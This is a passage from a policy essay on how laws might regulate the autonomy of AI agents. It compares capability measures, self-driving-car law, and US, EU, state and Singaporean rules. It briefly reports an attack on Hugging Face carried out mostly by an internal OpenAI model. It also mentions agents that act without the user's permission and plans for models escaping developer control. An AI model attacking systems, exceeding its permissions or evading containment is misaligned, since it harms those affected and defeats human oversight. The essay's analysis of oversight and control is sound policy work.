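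The true value behind the 12-hour estimate could be anywhere from 5 to 61 hours. METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the newest models fail few of its tasks. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had counted as successes. Companies have released stronger models since May, so a regulator who wrote a time horizon into law would be relying on a test that already can't reliably measure the strongest models.

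Testing agents on longer tasks would still not measure their autonomy. A time horizon describes how hard a task is, and METR warns against reading it as the time an agent can act alone. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. The five coding agents in the table share a model and tools, so METR would give them roughly the same horizon, although one writes nothing until the programmer asks and another publishes her website without asking her. A test of skill can't show whether a company or a user has given an agent permission to act.

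Feng and colleagues suggest a test that comes closer. The agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If it misses a chosen success rate, a user starts approving its requests, and in later rounds gives advice and shares the work, until the agent reaches the target. The agent's autonomy level depends on how much help it needed. This again mixes skill with permission. The agent that reserved the wrong library book would need a lot of help to pass, so it would get a low level even though nothing stopped it from acting alone. An inspector might learn more by counting how many consequential actions an agent takes between human decisions.

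AI companies' safety frameworks mostly define their autonomy thresholds by capability too. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 set one at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. An earlier checkpoint was the ability to do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours, and Anthropic aimed to have stronger security in place by the time a model reached it. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 set its "High" threshold for self-improvement at a model that helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would.

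Companies revise these documents often, but the approach makes sense as a warning of what a model could do if someone let it run unmonitored. The approach can't show whether anyone has done so. OpenAI's agents in July 2026, for example, were equally capable with or without monitoring.

### Self-driving cars

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 already moves responsibility from a person to a company when a vehicle drives itself. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The definition depends on whether the driver is allowed to stop watching the road, so a car that needs watching is not autonomous, however well it steers.

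The government has to authorise a vehicle for this kind of use, and a named company is then responsible for how the vehicle drives. The person in the driving seat becomes the "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, prosecutors can't charge her with speeding or running a red light. She still has to keep the car insured and take over when it gives her proper warning. If the car breaks traffic law, the regulator can fine the company or withdraw its authorisation. The government planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

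The Act can draw this line because it covers only one task, driving. Self-driving cars must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and most people have a fair idea of what that means. An authorisation can also limit a car to particular roads or conditions. No comparable standard exists for a general agent, because no person is careful and competent at every task it might attempt. An authority could approve an agent for one task, such as handling refunds for an online shop, but that agent would be narrow rather than general.

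Handing control back to a person is also harder for an agent than for a self-driving car. A driver can take in the road within seconds, and if she doesn't respond, the car can stop. A programmer whose agent asks for help after three hours may have to read three hours of work first. If the agent was halfway through moving customer records to a new database, stopping could do more damage than continuing.

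The comparison between self-driving cars and general agents is weakest on who makes the choices. A user-in-charge has immunity because she doesn't make the driving decisions, and asking a car to go somewhere is rarely a crime. Users of general agents choose the goal, and deployers choose the tools. A similar immunity would protect someone who told an agent to break into a competitor's computers. A car also comes as one product from one company, whereas a model's developer may never see the scaffold someone else builds around it.

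Legislators could still copy the rule that nobody may switch on the autonomous mode until a company with enough money has accepted responsibility for it. That would work for a payments agent from a large bank, but it would be much harder to apply to an open-source scaffold like the one that booked Andrew's gym class.

### What triggers a duty

Most AI laws and bills don't work like the British Act. Their duties usually depend on the size of the model or the company.

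| Law or proposal | What brings someone under it | Does autonomy itself trigger a duty? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A sensitive use, or a very powerful general-purpose model | No, but it can affect which duties apply |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Computing used in training, and revenue | No |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Computing, revenue and spending on AI | No |
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | No |
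| SAFE AI Act | Internal or external use of a frontier model | No, but officials could require human oversight |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An emergency | No |
| AI AGENT Act | Software that acts for a user | In part |
| Singapore's framework | Nothing, since it is voluntary | No, but it recommends limits |

The EU's AI Act defines an AI system partly by its "varying levels of autonomy", which covers almost any AI product. Its heavier duties depend on what a system is used for, so an agent that selects job applicants is high-risk, while one that orders banners is not. The Act can exempt a system from these duties if it only does preparatory work for a person's decision, and it requires human oversight of high-risk systems to match their level of autonomy. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, until December 2027 at the latest for most uses.

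Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, and these are heaviest for models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when a model's training uses more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate smaller models, and may consider, among other things, a model's level of autonomy, which the Act lists alongside capability benchmarks. European law therefore confuses autonomy with capability, as the companies' frameworks do.

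California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers of these models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework. New York will require the same from January 2027, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois has a similar law and will add yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. A company that sells a model as a chatbot doesn't cross any extra threshold by also selling it as an agent that works unsupervised for a week.

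Autonomy does form part of the definition of the disasters these frameworks have to address. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers cyberattacks that a model carries out "with no meaningful human oversight or intervention", but only where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The attack on Hugging Face fell far below those thresholds. The text also lists loss of control over a model as a "critical safety incident", with no minimum level of harm, so developers would at least need a plan for a model escaping their control.

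The FRONTIER text uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as California. It defines a large developer as one that has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. Independent assessment applies only to companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. Officials could raise these thresholds but not lower them, and being unable to lower them would be a mistake if dangerous models become cheaper to train. FAI, an American think tank, notes that the July version would also let the government suspend a model's development or deployment.

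Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues compare her new version, FRONTIER, with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before each release, much like a licence, while FRONTIER would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent organisations to test models. SAFE would put government evaluators inside the companies and require models to meet government standards.

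SAFE also comes closest of the three to regulating permission. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI, require developers to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI could use this power to ban fully automated AI research. A company could break such a rule by removing people from the process, without changing its model. But CAISI would have to define "meaningful", because a researcher who approves 200 requests a day without reading them does not provide meaningful oversight. The sponsors also promise civil penalties and emergency powers (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

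Other bills deal with systems already running. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, under which the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Senator John Kennedy tried to advance a separate AI Emergency Button Act in September, but the Senate blocked it, as The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports. The Stop Rogue AI Act focuses more on agents and seeks national standards for finding, monitoring and shutting down dangerous ones inside government and corporate networks, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026).

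Under Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, the Federal Trade Commission would set safety and identity standards and accredit independent bodies to review companies that provide agents. Every agent would be tied to the identity of a human operator, and users could grant or withdraw its permission to act, according to 商傳媒's *美國參議員推AI代理人法案 促建立聯邦審核信任名單* (2026). CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026) reports that Warner also wants agents to behave like fiduciaries, who must put their clients' interests first. These duties would apply when software acts for someone, but they don't seem to increase as it acts more independently, so an agent that asks before every purchase would have much the same duties as one that never asks.

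Singapore's framework handles autonomy more directly. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and permissions, and to require human approval at checkpoints, such as before payments or deletions that can't be undone. It can be this flexible partly because it is voluntary, so no judge has to decide whether a company put its checkpoints in the right places.

The American government may already be licensing models in practice. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the administration has not published its framework for testing models before release. Outsiders therefore can't tell which models it covers, let alone whether a model's autonomy affects coverage.

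A new federal law could also override state laws. DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that a June draft might override all three state laws. A September Senate draft would have overridden state AI laws while letting the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. None of the three newer bills would override stronger state laws. Their chances of passing depend largely on the Congress that meets in January 2027, in which Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

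### Open weights, internal use and foreign developers

A limit on autonomy is hardest to enforce once a model's weights are public. Anyone who downloads the model can write a scaffold with no approval step, and a certificate for the original agent would not apply to the modified one. An order to shut the model down could close the developer's service, but copies on other people's computers would keep running.

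Regulators have the best chance to act before a model's weights are released. The July FRONTIER text treats releasing the weights as a "substantial modification" that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. After release, the bill's main duties would not apply to most people who turn the model into an agent, because they haven't spent $1 billion on AI.

Rules that apply only at release don't cover what companies do with models beforehand. Most of the attack on Hugging Face came from a model that OpenAI never meant to sell. METR judged in May that companies' internal models probably had a 50% horizon of 16 hours or more, so the most capable agents may be ones that no customer has seen. California already requires large developers to summarize for the state how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use. FRONTIER defines "deploy" only as making a model available to others, but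 it would still require developers to explain how they decide whether to use a model internally.

The attack increased the pressure to legislate further. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the FRONTIER Act to cover the containment of models. In September, a coalition including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute wrote to the Senate asking for more examination of models before companies deploy them internally or externally (ARI, 2026). The SAFE AI Act would require such examination. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how far AI systems develop their own successors autonomously, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

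Inspectors need access to a company to enforce a rule on its internal use of agents. Without it, they can buy and test a product, but they can't see an agent on the company's own servers, or how many of its requests the researchers approved without reading. Evaluators inside the company could check the logs. Employees' warnings can also help, if managers listen. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed staff warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule. Anthropic has promised to give outside evaluators embedded access, and Altman said OpenAI would match the promise, but either company could back out.

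Regulators may be unable to enforce the law against a foreign developer. The EU's AI Act applies to companies that put general-purpose models on the European market, wherever they are based, and requires most of those outside the EU to appoint a representative there. This works for companies that want European customers, but has little effect on those that publish their models' weights and have no staff or money in Europe.

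Governments can still regulate the domestic businesses that foreign agents have to deal with. Warner's draft would require online platforms with more than 50 million monthly customers or subscribers to let users choose at least one approved agent provider. If the law also let these platforms turn away agents with no identified operator, it would reach foreign and open-weight agents without anyone having to find the developer. But an agent that logs in through its user's browser can look just like the user, so the platforms would need a way to tell the two apart.
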